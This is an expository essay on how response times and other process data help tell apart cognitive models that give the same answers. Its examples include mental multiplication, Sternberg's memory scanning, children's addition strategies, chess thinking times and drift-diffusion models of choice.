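# Response times and intermediate steps as evidence of simulated cognitive processes

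## What is the difference between predicting an answer and modelling how it was reached?

Cognitive scientists state many of their theories as models, which are equations or computer programs that should behave as a person does. Two models can give the same answers as a person but reach them in different ways. To tell such models apart, researchers collect process data, which are observations made between the question and the answer. The simplest is the response time, which is how long a person takes to answer. Researchers also record where people look, which pieces of information they open, which partial solutions they produce and what they report while they work.

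Machine-learning researchers have recently started training models to predict such records. Some chess models, for example, predict how long a human player will think before a move. A model that does this well might go through something like the player's thinking, or it might only have learned which kinds of position take people a long time.

### Three programs and one multiplication

Three small programs could respond to the problem 47 × 36 in different ways. A lookup program finds 1692 in a table of all products up to 99 × 99. A long-multiplication program calculates 47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds them to get 1692. An estimator does no multiplication and uses the number of digits in the two numbers to guess how long a person would need, say 20 seconds.

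Anyone who sees only the answers cannot tell the lookup program from the long-multiplication program, since both are right every time. Judged only on whether they give the same final answers or choices as people, both are outcome-level models. A process-level model must also go through the same intermediate states as the person, in the same order. Only the long-multiplication program is a candidate for this, at least for a pupil with pencil and paper. Even that program could fail, because many schools teach children to start with the units. The pupil's page would then show 282 above 1410, and a program that produces 1410 first has the right partial products in the wrong order. For 7 × 8, the lookup program may be the better account of what many adults do, because they simply remember 56.

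Suppose the estimator allows four seconds for every pair of digits that long multiplication would combine, plus four seconds for everything else. Two digits by two digits makes four pairs, hence the 20 seconds. This could fit people's times rather well, because the number of pairs is the number of small multiplications in the written method, yet the estimator performs none of them. It would also predict 20 seconds for 40 × 30, which takes a person a moment. A programmer could fix that with a rule about zeros, but carrying is harder to account for. Whether 47 × 6 involves a carry depends on whether 6 × 7 is more than 9, so an estimator that allowed for carries would have to do, or look up, some of the same arithmetic as the person.

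### Levels of description

Most of the field takes its vocabulary for these differences from Marr (1982), a vision researcher who held that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level, the computational theory, describes what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level describes how the device computes, including a representation for the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. Marr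 noted that a child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, with a brain in place of wires and transistors.

The levels constrain each other only loosely, and one function usually has several algorithms. The lookup and long-multiplication programs agree at the top level but differ at the middle one. The estimator differs from both at the top level because it computes a different function, from numbers of digits to seconds. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators remember the "what" of Marr's top level and forget the "why", which ties the function to a task in the world. Multiplication suits pricing 47 tickets at 36 pounds each, while a time estimate suits deciding how many sums to put in an exam.

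Marr also observed that each representation makes some things easy and others hard. In Arabic numerals, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2; in binary, the reverse is true. Two devices can therefore compute the same function but differ in which problems are difficult for them, and response-time methods use that difference as evidence about the algorithm.

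The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related distinction. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for the same input, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same procedure, even on different hardware. The lookup and long-multiplication programs are weakly equivalent within the range of the table, while the child and the cash register may be strongly equivalent. Pylyshyn also warned that a computational theory can fit almost any particular set of observations if it can be adjusted freely enough after the fact, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the procedure it proposes. He had hand-written programs in mind, but the warning applies even more to a network with millions of adjustable numbers.

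In practice, researchers disagree about which models are process models. Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020), in *A framework for building cognitive process models*, asked 62 researchers which of 116 cognitive models were process models. Agreement was .27 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement; the usual benchmark for good agreement is .60. Marr's middle level did not resolve the disagreement. Of the 38 respondents who knew his scheme, 20 leaned towards saying that it makes clear what a process model is and 16 leaned the other way.

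Jarecki and her colleagues propose a stricter test. A process model must have at least one intermediate stage between input and output, and that stage must yield predictions that researchers can check separately from the final answer. Prospect theory, the best-known account of choices between gambles, has no such stage. It multiplies a subjective value for each payoff by a subjective weight for its probability, but leaves open whether the mind deals with payoffs first, probabilities first or both at once. The priority heuristic, a rival account, passes the test. It has people compare two gambles on one feature at a time and stop as soon as a feature decides the choice, so it predicts both which gamble they choose and that they choose faster when they stop early. When other researchers tested it, they found support for its predictions about choices but not for those about the process. The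 heuristic may still be useful, but these results show that a model can predict choices well and the process badly, which data on choices alone would not have revealed.

### The "as if" defence

Many economists would answer that the hidden failure does not matter. The classic statement of this view is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". Friedman argued that one could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he plays as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls and solved them instantly. Nobody believes that he does, but the prediction works because a player who could not reach essentially the same result would not be an expert. For Friedman, the only proper test of a hypothesis was whether its predictions were accurate enough for the class of phenomena it set out to explain. On this view, economists may assume that firms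 maximise profit as if they solved the economist's equations, even if their managers have never seen those equations.

A second example of Friedman's fits the defence less well than he seems to have thought. The leaves of a tree grow as if each one sought the most sunlight, and this fiction predicts fairly well where they will be dense. Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation, that sunlight makes leaves grow, because it belongs to a wider theory with more implications that observation could contradict. He denied that its greater realism mattered. People usually argue for process-level models on the same ground, that they can be tested against more kinds of evidence.

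The economic theorists Gul and Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) that data about the brain cannot refute economic models, because the models make no assumptions about what happens there. In *The case for mindful economics*, the behavioural economist Colin Camerer replies that part of their argument defines economics as excluding everything except choices, and that "there is no debating a definition". His substantive reply is that other data, such as response times and eye movements, help to predict choices. Theorists produce explanations faster than experimenters can collect the choices needed to distinguish between those explanations. He counts about a dozen theories of why people avoid bets with unknown odds, all of which explain the basic finding.

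Camerer also reports an experiment he ran with colleagues, in which people who minded unknown odds less showed less activity in a region at the front of the brain. The team extrapolated this relationship to zero activity to predict that patients with damage to the region would choose as if their attitude to unknown odds had a value of .85. Later tests of such patients gave .82. This is a single study from an interested party, and it used brain scans rather than response times, but economics based only on choices could not have produced this kind of result.

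Clithero, Tankersley and Huettel (2008), in *Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, accept that choices would in principle be enough to refute any economic model, but object that nobody can collect every choice in every condition. Evidence about mechanism is therefore useful for deciding which experiments to run next.

The "as if" defence seems sound for a fixed purpose and a familiar range of cases. Someone who wants products of two-digit numbers has no reason to prefer a long-multiplication program to a lookup table. But the table has no entry for 147 × 36, while the program can still calculate it. How a model produces its answers determines what it will do in untested cases. And when a hypothesis is about the process itself, such as "people stop at the first decisive feature", Friedman's own standard makes process data relevant, because the process is among the phenomena to be explained.

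### Networks that predict a clock

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. It receives its input, such as a chess position, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up in many different combinations and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer gives the output. The weights start out random, and so does the output. During training, a program measures how far each output is from the recorded answer, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the network predicts that a player spent 12 seconds on a move and the recorded time is 20, the error is 8 seconds, and the next prediction for a similar position will be a little higher. After millions of such corrections the predictions may be very good,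 but nobody has specified what the middle layers should compute.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The number of layers is fixed, so every pass takes the same amount of computation. A chess position in which any player would immediately recapture a piece takes as much arithmetic as one that a grandmaster would think about for half an hour. Deliberation, in the sense that matters here, is computation that compares options before one is chosen and whose amount varies with the problem. A single forward pass cannot vary its amount of computation, although a network might leave much of its fixed capacity idle on easy inputs. The network's running time therefore carries no information about difficulty, which appears, if anywhere, in the number it outputs.

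Jarecki and colleagues point out that whether an observation counts as process data depends on the model, since eye movements are process data for someone who studies decisions but output for someone who studies reading. They also note that machine-learning tools need not predict anything about process. If a network is trained to predict thinking times, the thinking time is its output, so under the definitions above, even a close match to the player's times makes it only an outcome-level model. Its internal states might still resemble the player's, but showing that would take separate evidence.

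Much of this work uses data from chess because the game is played with a clock. Each player's time runs down only on their own turn, and a player who runs out normally loses. A time control of "3+2" gives each player three minutes, plus two seconds after every move; classical tournament games allow hours. Researchers can calculate the thinking time for each move from the clock. For example, a player who goes from 2:40 to 2:31 in a 3+2 game has thought for 11 seconds, the nine lost plus the two added. A player's Elo rating measures strength. It rises with wins and falls with losses, and a 100-point advantage means an expected score of about 64%. Chess engines are programs that play far better than any human, and most of them choose moves by look-ahead search, which means examining possible future moves and replies. Researchers use the engines' evaluations to judge how good a human move was.

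A network that predicts how many seconds a player will spend on a chess position looks most like the estimator in the multiplication example, since it need not output a move, just as the estimator never computes 1692. But a chess position has no digits to count, and a player may stop to think because of a threat three moves deep, which is closer to the carry in 47 × 6 than to the length of the numbers. The network might have learned surface signs that go with long thinking times, something closer to a large table of familiar patterns, or part of the calculation itself.

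The question matters for AI because developers build language models largely by training networks to predict what people write. Some argue that predicting an agent accurately requires running something like an agent. If so, training for prediction alone could produce systems that plan, even if no one intended it. If surface signs are enough for accurate prediction, a low prediction error is much weaker evidence of what the network contains.

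## How can response times reveal the steps of a mental calculation?

Someone who works out 47 × 36 in 20 seconds spends part of that time reading the digits, part multiplying and carrying, and part giving the answer, but a clock measures only the total. Psychologists have two main ways to study the parts. They can remove a step from a task and measure how much faster people respond, or make a step harder and measure how much slower they respond.

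### Taking a step out

In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders estimated how long a mental step takes by comparing tasks with and without it. A simple task has one signal and one response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. A choice task has several signals, each with its own response, such as the left hand for a red light and the right hand for a white one. In a third task, now called go/no-go, there are several signals but people respond to only one, so they have to tell the signals apart but not choose between responses. Donders took the choice time minus the go/no-go time as the time needed to choose a response, and the go/no-go time minus the simple time as the time needed to tell the signals apart.

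Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give some of the differences he measured between paired tasks. People took 0.067 seconds longer to signal which side they had felt something on than to signal only that they had felt it. Signalling whether a light was red or white took 0.154 seconds longer than signalling that it had appeared. The slides describe the experiments as flawed and underpowered by modern standards.

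The subtraction is valid only if the steps that the two tasks share take the same time in both. Psychologists call this the assumption of pure insertion, and it can easily fail. A person who knows they will need only their left hand can get it ready before the light comes on, but someone who may need either hand cannot prepare as well. Subtracting one time from the other then counts the delay from poorer preparation as time spent choosing.

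A fourth task can check whether the times of the added steps sum, as the subtraction method assumes. Suppose a basic task takes 200 milliseconds, adding one step brings it to 250, and adding a different step instead brings it to 280. With both steps added, the time should be 330. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, credits this test to a 1966 paper by Taylor and remarks that people who use the subtraction method have often tested none of its assumptions. According to Sanders, in *Reaction Processes*, psychologists who returned to the idea of stages in the late 1960s realised that nobody had ever seriously tested Donders' hypothesis in an experiment.

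### Making a step harder

Saul Sternberg, an American psychologist, proposed the additive-factors method in 1969. It leaves every step in place and changes how long some of them take. Suppose a task consists of step A followed by step B, and the response comes when both are complete. One factor, F, affects only how long A takes, and another, G, affects only how long B takes. The response time is then

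RT = T_A(F) + T_B(G).

If making F harder adds 60 milliseconds and making G harder adds 100, making both harder must add 160. Psychologists test this by running all four combinations of easy and hard. If the combined increase is clearly more or less than 160, either the factors affect a common step or the steps overlap in time. The rule holds for average times even when the durations of A and B are correlated, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means.

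Instead of pure insertion, the method assumes that the steps follow one another without overlapping and that each factor affects only its own step. It also requires people to keep doing the task the same way. Sternberg warns that if a change in difficulty replaces one operation with another, the experimenter is comparing two processes rather than dividing one into parts.

When two delays in a response add up, this suggests that the task has two successive steps, but does not prove it. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters while trying to ignore the word, which may name another colour. Stafford and colleagues found that pale colours and conflicting words each slowed people down, and that the two delays added. This fits a step that identifies the colour followed by a step that finds and says its name. Stafford and Gurney argued that a single process could produce the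 same pattern, and concluded that the method's assumptions were untenable. *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) replies that the delays in their simulation did not add. A conflicting word caused a simulated delay of 1.77 units for the palest colour, 1.00 for a middling one and 1.47 for the strongest, when additivity requires the delay to stay the same. Sternberg accepts, however, that additive delays only support the idea of successive steps. Some models whose steps overlap also predict them, though in all the ones he knows of, the delays add because distinct processes respond to different factors.

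### A constant cost per item

Some mental operations seem to repeat, and an experimenter can vary the number of repetitions. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966), eight students memorised one to six digits on each trial. Two seconds after the last digit, they received a warning signal and then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit was in the memorised set and another if it was not. They were wrong on only 1.3% of trials, so nearly all the response times come from correct answers.

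Average response time rose by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit in memory. A straight line from about 435 milliseconds for one digit to about 625 for six accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, at 25 to 30 digits a second. That is about four times as fast as people can silently say digits to themselves, so the comparison is probably not inner speech.

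The slope is also evidence of when the search stops. If the digit is absent from a set of six, a person has to check all six. If it is present and the search stops at the match, the person needs three and a half comparisons on average. "Yes" answers should then be faster than "no" answers by two and a half comparisons, or about 95 milliseconds, and their line should be half as steep. For sets of two to six digits, the two lines were parallel to within the margin of error. Sternberg concluded that the search runs through the whole set even after it has found a match. This could be faster than stopping to check for a match after every comparison.

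A straight line alone does not rule out comparing all the digits at once, since the slowest of six simultaneous comparisons will usually take longer than the slowest of two. Sternberg calculated the largest increase in response time that such a process could produce if the comparison times were independent, and the observed increase was larger. Other parallel processes can still mimic a serial one. Critics have disputed his account ever since, and Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, a teaching page, reports that Sternberg reviewed the evidence in 2016 and favored the original theory.

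### Counting in the first grade

Children's addition seems to suit the same approach, because counting is a repeated operation that children often do aloud. Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Counting Models for Performance Data Addition Facts*, gave 30 American first-graders all 21 sums with a total of five or less. Each child answered by pressing one of six buttons, numbered 0 to 5, to give the missing number. Because the children made few errors, the researchers compared models using the response times for correct answers.

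They imagined a counter in the child's head that can be set to any number and then moved up one step at a time. Setting it takes a fixed time α and each step takes a time β, so a problem that needs x steps takes T = α + βx. A child could use the counter in five natural ways: start at zero and count out both numbers, or start at the left-hand, right-hand, smaller or larger number and count up by the other. Starting from the larger number is called the min model, because x is then the smaller number, or minimum.

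In the min model, a child solves 3 + 6 by starting at 6 and counting 7, 8, 9, which takes three steps. For 2 + 7, the child starts at 7 and counts 8, 9, which takes two. The model therefore predicts that 3 + 6 takes longer by β, the time per step. In the rival sum model, the child counts out the whole sum, so both problems take nine steps and the same amount of time. For some pairs, the models predict opposite orders. The min model predicts a faster response to 9 + 1 than to 3 + 3, because 9 + 1 takes one step instead of three, while the sum model predicts a slower one, because it takes ten steps instead of six.

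When fitted to the children's averages, the min model had α = 3.26 seconds and β = 0.71, and the sum model had α = 2.96 seconds and β = 0.216. If these values held for larger numbers, the min model would predict about 5.4 seconds for 3 + 6 and 4.7 seconds for 2 + 7, while the sum model would predict about 4.9 seconds for both.

These two models fitted best of the five, and the min model was the better of them. Judging by mean squared error, its predictions were typically off by about half a second, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 seconds for the three worst models. The clearest evidence against the sum model comes from two problems with the same total: children took an average of 3.03 seconds for 5 + 0 and 4.53 for 4 + 1. The sum model must predict the same time for both, about 4.05 seconds. The min model predicts 3.26 and 3.97, a difference in the right direction but too small.

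Suppes and Groen were cautious about their results, which could rule out some ways of counting but could not establish that the children counted. The problems had totals of five or less, so the smaller number was always 0, 1 or 2, and nearly every problem contained a 0 or a 1. Children might have used special rules for 0 and 1, such as "adding nothing changes nothing", instead of counting. Teachers had apparently not taught them to count up from the larger number. The equation also assumes that every child solves a given problem in the same way, which Suppes and Groen noted might be false. A model in which children look up the answer in a table can make exactly the same predictions as the min model, given suitable assumptions about how long it takes to scan the table.

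Slower responses to larger numbers don't show whether people count or retrieve answers from memory. *Cognitive Processing Strategies for Complex Addition* (Widaman, Geary and colleagues, 1985) reports that Groen and Parkman's 1972 analysis of simple addition found that the sum and the smaller number explained nearly equal amounts of the variation in response times. This is less surprising given that the correlation between the two is about .86 over the hundred problems from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Groen and Parkman concluded that people retrieve the answers from memory and count up from the larger number only when retrieval fails. In 1978, Ashcraft and Battaglia found that the square of the sum was the best predictor, and proposed that people search a mental table whose rows and columns are further apart for larger numbers.

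Widaman and colleagues then studied individual adults. In two sessions a week apart, 22 students judged whether additions were correct. The min model best fitted the group's average times for single-digit problems, but individually it was the best fit for only 13 of the 22 students in the first session and 12 in the second. Only half of the students had the same best-fitting model in both sessions.

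Averaging can hide the structure of a task in the same way. *Small is beautiful* (2018), a defence of experiments that study a few people intensively, simulates the additive-factors method to illustrate the danger of averaging over people who do a task differently. Suppose two difficulties together slow one person by 40 milliseconds more than the sum of their separate effects, and another person by 40 milliseconds less. The average of their results is perfectly additive, although neither person's results are.

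### The children who did not count up

By the 1980s, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. This account's predictions had held in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and for individual children as well as groups. Robert Siegler's 1987 study, "The Perils of Averaging Data Over Strategies", challenged the account by timing young children's answers, as others had done, and also using what the children said about how they had solved each problem. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) summarises the results.

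When he averaged over all trials, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as in earlier studies. From those averages alone, he would have reached the usual conclusion that children count up from the larger number. But the children reported five different approaches, and most children reported at least three. They said they had counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. Their other approaches included counting from one and remembering the answer.

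Children's reports might be wrong. In a later study, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. To check the reports, Siegler sorted the response times by what the child had reported on each trial. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variation in times, more than in earlier studies or in his data as a whole. For each of the other reported approaches, it explained less than 40%. If the reports had been unrelated to what the children did, sorting the times by them would not have produced such a large difference in how well the model fit.

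Siegler found that the children chose their method to suit the problem, which may help explain why average times followed the min model when most trials did not. The children tended to remember the answer when both numbers were small and to count from one when both were large. Average time could then rise with the smaller number partly because harder problems bring out slower methods. For example, in a hypothetical class where no child ever counts up from the larger number, remembering the answer might always take 2 seconds, while counting from one takes 1 second plus 1 second for every number up to the total.

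| Problem | Time if counting from one | Share of trials counting from one | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 1 | 7 s | 20% | 3 s |
| 5 + 2 | 8 s | 33% | 4 s |
| 5 + 3 | 9 s | 43% | 5 s |
| 5 + 4 | 10 s | 50% | 6 s |

The averages are exactly 2 seconds plus 1 second for each unit of the smaller number, so the min model fits them perfectly even though no child in the class uses it.

The additive-factors method has to guard against this failure, since changing the numbers changed the operation as well as its length. In response, Siegler modeled the choice of method with a computer simulation. It picks an approach with a probability that depends on how fast and accurate each one has been, on that problem and in general. If it picks memory, it draws an answer in proportion to how strongly each possible answer has become associated with the problem, and states it only if the association is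 strong enough. Otherwise it picks again. The simulation came to count up from the larger number often for 9 + 1, where doing so reduces the counting by nine-tenths. It came to count from one more often for 5 + 5, where counting up from 5 reduces the counting by only half and is harder for a young child to start. Kindergarteners and first graders show the same difference. In *Age-Related Changes in Children’s Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found nine strategies in use among third and fifth graders, so this variety is not confined to beginners.

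### Training on averages

A network trained on the average time for each problem in the invented class could learn to predict 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds without error. It would not need to represent counting from one, remembering, or the choice between them. If researchers found a quantity inside it that tracked the smaller number, they might think the network had learned how children add, when it had only learned a regularity in the averages.

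Training a network on individual times does not necessarily help. If the training penalises squared errors, the best single prediction for a problem is still the mean of the recorded times. For 5 + 4 that is 6 seconds, although every child in the class takes either 2 seconds or 10. A network that predicted the whole distribution of times would have to produce both clusters, which would bring it closer to the children's behaviour, but different mixtures of processes can produce the same distribution.

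A predictor fitted to response times can fail when the problems change. In a later experiment, Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds problems such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which take a lot of work to solve by counting from one but are easy to solve by counting up from the larger number. Within two sessions, the share of counting trials on which the children used the easier method rose from 15% to 65%, and it stayed up when they returned to ordinary problems. A predictor fitted to the earlier times would have predicted that 24 + 3 takes about as long as counting to 27, but a child who had changed method needed only three counts.

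Predicting chess thinking times raises a similar difficulty. After the opening, positions seldom repeat, so the training data usually contain only one time for each position, and a network has to combine data from similar positions. If one player replies from memory in 3 seconds and another calculates for 40 seconds in a similar position, a network trained to minimize squared error will predict a time between the two, which matches neither player.

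## Do choices and response times together identify the process behind them?

Sternberg's students and Suppes and Groen's first-graders made few mistakes, so the researchers could rely almost entirely on response times for correct answers. In harder tasks, people give up accuracy for speed. Someone who answers quickly may find the problem easy or may be hasty, and the error rate helps show which. Psychologists therefore use models that predict choices and response times together. The best known is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978.

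### The drift-diffusion model

The drift diffusion model covers quick decisions between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is moving left or right. *The Drift Diffusion Model*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a person who gathers evidence over time, keeps a running total of the difference in evidence between the options, and stops when the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option. The total starts halfway between the boundaries, which are a distance a apart. It moves towards the correct boundary at an average speed v, called the drift, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The drift is high when the person finds the problem easy, and a is large when the person is cautious and wants a lot of evidence before answering.

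In the simplest version, the noise has a fixed size of one unit. If there were no boundaries, the total would move by v in one second on average, with a standard deviation of 1. When the total reaches a boundary, the odds that the person has picked the right option are e^(av) to 1, so

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av)).

The average decision time follows from where the total ends up. It finishes a/2 above its start on correct trials and a/2 below it on errors. If P is the accuracy, the total finishes (a/2)(2P − 1) above its start on average, and it gets there at an average speed of v. Dividing the distance by the speed gives

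mean decision time = (a/2v)(2P − 1) = (a/2v) tanh(av/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is only a shorter way of writing 2P − 1 in terms of a and v.

Suppose Anna finds the dots hard to judge and takes care, with v = 1 and a = 2. Ben finds them easy and hurries, with v = 2 and a = 1. The product av is 2 for both, so both stop at odds of about 7.4 to 1 and are right 88% of the time. Nobody could distinguish them by their choices alone, but Anna takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide, and Ben takes 0.19. Accuracy fixes the product av, and the average time then fixes the ratio a/v, so together they determine v and a. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues, 2020) recommends fitting such models because trading accuracy for speed can hide differences in people's underlying ability.

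A measured response time also includes the time Anna needs to see the dots and press a key, which psychologists call non-decision time. If this takes Anna 0.30 seconds and Ben 0.87, both have an average response time of 1.06 seconds. Their decision times still differ in spread, with a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds for Anna and 0.15 for Ben. Researchers therefore usually fit the whole distribution of response times instead of the average.

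This simple version predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct answers, but in real experiments they often do not. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) explain in *Winner takes all!* that theorists dealt with this by letting parts of the model vary from trial to trial. For example, suppose that a person with a = 2 has a drift of 2 on half the trials and no drift on the other half. On the easy trials, they are right 98% of the time and take 0.48 seconds on average. On the impossible trials, they guess and take one second on average. Nearly all the errors come from the impossible trials, so errors take 0.98 seconds on average and correct answers take 0.66. If the starting point varies instead, errors tend to be fast, because they happen mostly when the total starts close to the wrong boundary.

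Researchers also add variability across trials to other models of the same family. In *A Comparison of Sequential Sampling Models for Two-Choice Reaction Time*, Ratcliff and Smith (2004) included some in all four of the rival models they fitted to three experiments.

### Predicting new choices

If the drift-diffusion model captures something about how people decide, fitting it to both choices and response times should improve its predictions of new choices. Economists usually predict choices with the logistic model, which converts the difference in value between two options into a probability of choosing one of them and ignores response times. Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, found in two experiments that the drift-diffusion model predicted new choices more accurately than the logistic model did. It also predicted response times not used in the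 fitting, which the logistic model cannot do.

The gain was small when two items had very similar or very different values and substantial in between, according to an earlier summary of the work, Clithero's *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*. This makes sense because any reasonable model predicts a nearly even split between items of very similar value and a nearly certain choice between items of very different value.

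Response times are most useful when a researcher has few choices to analyze. Suppose two people each make the same kind of choice ten times, with a = 2, one with a drift of 1 and the other with a drift of 2. The first has a 28% chance of picking the better option all ten times, so a perfect record does not show which person is which. Their average decision times also differ, at 0.76 and 0.48 seconds, which gives the researcher more evidence.

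However, Clithero both added response times and replaced the logistic formula with a model of the decision process, so the gain is not evidence for response times alone or for that particular model. A series of experiments on consumer choice has the same design. In *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions*, the drift-diffusion model predicted choices better than the logistic model used in marketing, and its advantage was larger for new consumers than for new choices by the same consumers.

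The drift-diffusion model can also supply a decision process for a theory that doesn't describe one, such as prospect theory. In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur use prospect theory to set the drift, so a person should decide quickly when one gamble is much better than the other. They fitted this combined model to 199,157 choices by 1,388 people because little research had examined how well it fits response times in choices between gambles.

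### What times reveal about preferences

When someone picks x over y on 60 occasions out of 100, economists usually conclude that the person prefers x. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how this can be wrong, using the example of a person choosing between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates. On 60% of occasions they take the certain payment, which they then value more than the ticket by at most 0.83 units. On the other 40%, they value the ticket more, by up to 2.31 units. Averaged over all occasions, they value the ticket more by 0.05 units. An economist who assumed that the fluctuations were symmetric would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the certain payment.

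Choice frequencies alone reveal nothing about average values without an assumption about the noise. With response times, one can instead assume that people choose faster when the difference in value at the moment of choice is bigger. Under this assumption, Alós-Ferrer and his colleagues prove that option x has at least as high an average value as option y if the person chose x at least as often as y within every time limit. Suppose that someone chose x 60 times and y 40 times. If x also led by 20 to 10 among choices made within one second, led by 45 to 25 within two seconds, and led at every other time limit, the person values x more. If y instead led by 15 to 5 among choices made within one second, the test would be inconclusive.

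The test is also inconclusive for the lottery ticket. The certain payment is chosen more often overall, but all the fastest choices are for the ticket, because only the ticket ever wins by more than 0.83. An economist who applied the test would learn nothing about the preference but would avoid the mistake.

If the economist assumes symmetric fluctuations, response times can predict choices between options that the person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time, and tea is better than coffee by an average of m. By symmetry, tea's advantage exceeds 2m as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. These occasions are the fastest quarter of the person's tea choices, so the slowest time in that quarter corresponds to an advantage of exactly 2m. If the person also chooses tea over milk 90% of the time, the slowest time in the fastest ninth of those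 choices corresponds to twice tea's average advantage over milk. If the time for coffee is longer than the time for milk, tea's average advantage over coffee is smaller, so the person likes coffee better than milk and should usually choose it. Comparing average times would not work, because the correct fraction of choices to use depends on how often the person chose each drink.

In the published version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) also apply their methods to data and report "remarkable prediction accuracy". Two earlier studies had found the link between response time and strength of preference in people's actual choices. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) asked people to choose between money now and more money later, and estimated how heavily they discounted the later money, once from the choices and once from the response times alone. The two estimates were nearly identical.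 Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, used response times to rank people by the strength of their preferences even when they had all made the same choice, and to predict which choices people would reverse.

The test by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues does not require knowing how people decide. They prove that it recovers the right preference from data generated by any standard drift-diffusion model, and by a large class of economic models with no assumptions about evidence accumulation. This generality makes the test useful to economists, but it also means the test cannot show which model is true. The test also depends on an assumed link between response time and value. If people sometimes choose the worse option quickly on impulse, the fastest choices are no longer a sign of strong preference.

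### Two processes with the same times

Two different processes can predict exactly the same data, which psychologists call mimicry. The mathematical psychologist James Townsend worked out the classic case in the early 1970s. In memory searches like Sternberg's, a process that compares the digits one at a time can predict the same data as one that compares them all at once.

Suppose a person checks two items at once. Each check finishes at random at a rate λ, which means that its chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been running. If λ is 10 per second, one check on its own takes 100 milliseconds on average. While both are running, the chance that one of them finishes is twice as high, so the first to finish takes 50 milliseconds on average. The other check is no closer to finishing than when it started, so it takes another 100 milliseconds on average. The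 person therefore takes 150 milliseconds on average to finish both.

Now suppose that the person checks one item at a time, in random order, at a rate of 2λ for the first item and λ for the second. The first check takes 50 milliseconds on average and the second takes 100. The two processes have the same averages and the same probability of finishing the first and second items by any given times, so no number of recorded times could distinguish them. An objection that a person has no reason to work at half speed on the second item would rest on plausibility rather than on the recorded times.

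A parallel process can produce the straight line that Sternberg found. Suppose a person divides a fixed capacity for making comparisons evenly among the digits in memory and, whenever one comparison finishes, divides its share among the rest. The total rate stays constant, so each extra digit adds the same amount to the average time. With a capacity of about 26 comparisons a second, that amount is 38 milliseconds, as in Sternberg's data. Sternberg's calculation does not rule out this process, because each comparison speeds up when another ends, so their times are not independent.

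### Models that can fit anything

Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved a much broader result about two leading kinds of decision model, the drift-diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, designed the linear ballistic accumulator to be easier to calculate with. It has a separate accumulator for each option, which rises in a straight line without noise. The first accumulator to reach a common threshold determines both the choice and the response time. Both kinds of model let the speed of accumulation vary from trial to trial. Jones and Dzhafarov showed that if the form of this variability is left open, either kind can match any possible pattern of choices and response times exactly.

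Accumulator models can fit any pattern of choices and response times if the modeller can freely choose how the speeds vary across trials. Suppose the threshold is 1, so that an accumulator rising at speed 2 reaches it in half a second. Someone chooses left after 0.5 seconds on 60% of trials, left after 0.8 seconds on 30%, and right after 1 second on 10%. The model fits these data perfectly if the left accumulator has a speed of 2 on 60% of trials and 1.25 on 30%, the right one has a speed of 1 on the remaining 10%, and the other accumulator stays at zero each time. The modeller could do the same for times that all fell on a prime number of milliseconds. The drift-diffusion model behaves the same way if the modeller shrinks its noise until the total moves in almost a straight line.

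In practice, modellers usually assume that the speeds follow a bell curve. Jones and Dzhafarov conclude that the predictions of both models come from assumptions like this, which researchers usually regard as technical details, and not from the accumulation of evidence towards a threshold.

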